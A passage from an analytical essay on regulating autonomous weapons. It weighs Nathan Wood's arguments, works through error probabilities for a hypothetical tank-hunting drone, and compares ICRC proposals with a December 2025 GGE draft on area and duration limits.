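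Proving a violation afterwards is harder. If tests correctly show that a drone picks the wrong target in one attack out of a hundred, the chance of at least one mistake in twenty attacks is still about 18 per cent. A single mistaken attack on a bus therefore doesn't prove that the drone was unpredictable. Investigators would need to know what the commander expected at launch, and why.

The most serious objection to rules based on effects is that the evidence of an autonomous weapon's effects comes from the army whose conduct is in question. Outsiders can burn a phosphorus wedge to see what it does, but they cannot repeat an army's drone trials without its software and target profiles. Even if the trials are honest, a drone that makes no mistakes in 300 of them could still have a true error rate of 1 per cent, since a drone with that rate would complete 300 trials without a mistake about one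 time in twenty. The December draft recommends testing, including realistic simulations, but does not require states to share the results with one another.

Nunn suggests borrowing from the CCW's protocol on explosive remnants of war by requiring armies to record what they used, where, and with what settings, and to share information that helps investigators. This would be useful, though investigators would still depend on the army for the information. Drafters can reduce that dependence by combining a rule on predictability with limits whose breach leaves visible evidence. If an army announces that its drones operate only within five kilometres of the front, and one hits a lorry forty kilometres away, investigators can tell that the army exceeded the limit without seeing its test results.

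### Wood's case against the critics

Nathan Wood, who studies military ethics at Hamburg University of Technology, argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that critics define autonomous weapons so broadly that their objections don't fit many of the weapons covered. Their definitions include everything that selects and engages targets after activation, such as homing torpedoes and missile defences. These critics object that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians, but a torpedo used against warships rarely has to. Other critics object that autonomous weapons are inherently unpredictable. Wood replies that two of them, Alexander Blanchard and Mariarosaria Taddeo, use a much narrower definition, limited to systems with learning or other abilities that would eventually make them unpredictable.

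Wood uses the broad definition too, so the complaint is about the conclusions that critics draw from it. The complaint is a strong argument against banning the whole category, but a weaker one against the ICRC's position, which would ban only the unpredictable and anti-personnel weapons and allow the torpedo within limits. The narrower definition would cover too little, since a drone with fixed software could search for people and still fall outside it.

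Wood applies the principle of distinction to attacks and not to weapons, so the test is whether a system is "predictable enough for a particular mission". Wood imagines an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians among the staff. A bomb would kill everyone inside. An autonomous drone that shoots people in combat dress or carrying weapons would kill the soldiers and three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle. Wood concludes that the law would normally require the commander to choose the drone. The ICRC's ban would forbid the drone, possibly leaving only the bomb.

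This is the hardest case for a ban on targeting people, and it resembles the American argument for the reservation to Protocol III. A defender of the ban can answer that a piloted drone might do better than either weapon and would still be lawful. The example also assumes that the commander knows how often the software will mistake a mop for a rifle in that building. Wood accepts in a footnote that an autonomous weapon guaranteed to kill every enemy combatant would be unlawful, because it would leave no survivors. Since this drone is expected to kill every soldier inside, it would need to recognise surrender. Wood thinks machines can do this, and cites South Korean sentry guns that reportedly recognise several signs of surrender.

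These answers weaken the example without refuting it. If the enemy had jammed the radio links and the drone was that accurate, the ban would lead to more civilian deaths in that attack. Defenders of the ban have to argue that it would save more lives elsewhere, for instance because armies that owned such drones would also use them in places where they had done less testing.

### One drone under a two-step rule

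Drafters can use function to define which weapons a treaty covers, and then use effects to set rules for what an army may do with them. Those rules would depend on predictability, the type of target, the area and the duration.

Suppose an army has a drone that searches an area for tanks and attacks the first vehicle that matches its target profile. In tests, its software mistook one in 200 tractors and excavators for a tank. The treaty covers the drone because it can identify, select and engage a target without an operator, and because its crew gives it only a category of target. Coverage doesn't depend on the manufacturer's purpose or on whether the drone has ever hurt anyone.

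On one mission, the crew sends the drone over five square kilometres of evacuated front line for half an hour. Even if two tractors remain there unnoticed, the chance that the drone mistakes either for a tank is about 1 per cent. On another, the crew sends it over 200 square kilometres around a town for six hours. If it passes 400 tractors and excavators before it finds a tank, the chance of at least one mistake is about 87 per cent, assuming that mistakes are independent. The drone and its software are the same both times, so no definition of the weapon could distinguish between the missions, but limits on the area and duration of its use can.

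The table compares the ICRC's proposals with the December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS for these missions and three others.

| Mission | ICRC's proposals | December 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks, evacuated front line, half an hour | Allowed, if a person can supervise the drone or it can disable itself | Allowed |
| Tanks, around a town, six hours | Forbidden, because civilians are present | Probably forbidden, because the commander cannot limit the harm |
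| Civilian pickup trucks that soldiers are using, evacuated front line | Forbidden, because the trucks are not military by nature | Depends on the commander's assessment |
| Soldiers on foot, evacuated front line | Forbidden | Depends on the commander's assessment, but the draft advises attacking only objects |
| Tanks, evacuated front line, with software that keeps learning in flight | Probably forbidden as unpredictable | Advised against, and forbidden if the commander cannot anticipate the effects |

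Under the stricter rule, an army could not send autonomous drones after the pickup trucks. Wood notes that Russia and Ukraine have both used civilian vehicles for assaults, so the army would give up real targets. But both countries have also used civilian vehicles to evacuate the wounded, and a drone might be unable to distinguish the two uses from its camera images. The ICRC wants the stricter rule because of this risk.

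The rules in the second step do not apply to a mission that falls outside the first. Under the September text, a mission might fall outside it if the crew picked one particular tank before launch. Only general law would then limit the weapon's search for that tank.

Neither the ICRC's list of limits nor the December draft contains figures, so each army would decide how large an area or how long a search is acceptable. A single figure for every weapon would be hard to justify, because a half-hour search poses more risk over a busy road than over open sea. Drafters could instead require the commander to record the area, the duration and the maximum number of engagements before each launch, and require the weapon to stay within those limits. The army would still choose the limits, but investigators could check whether the weapon had exceeded them.
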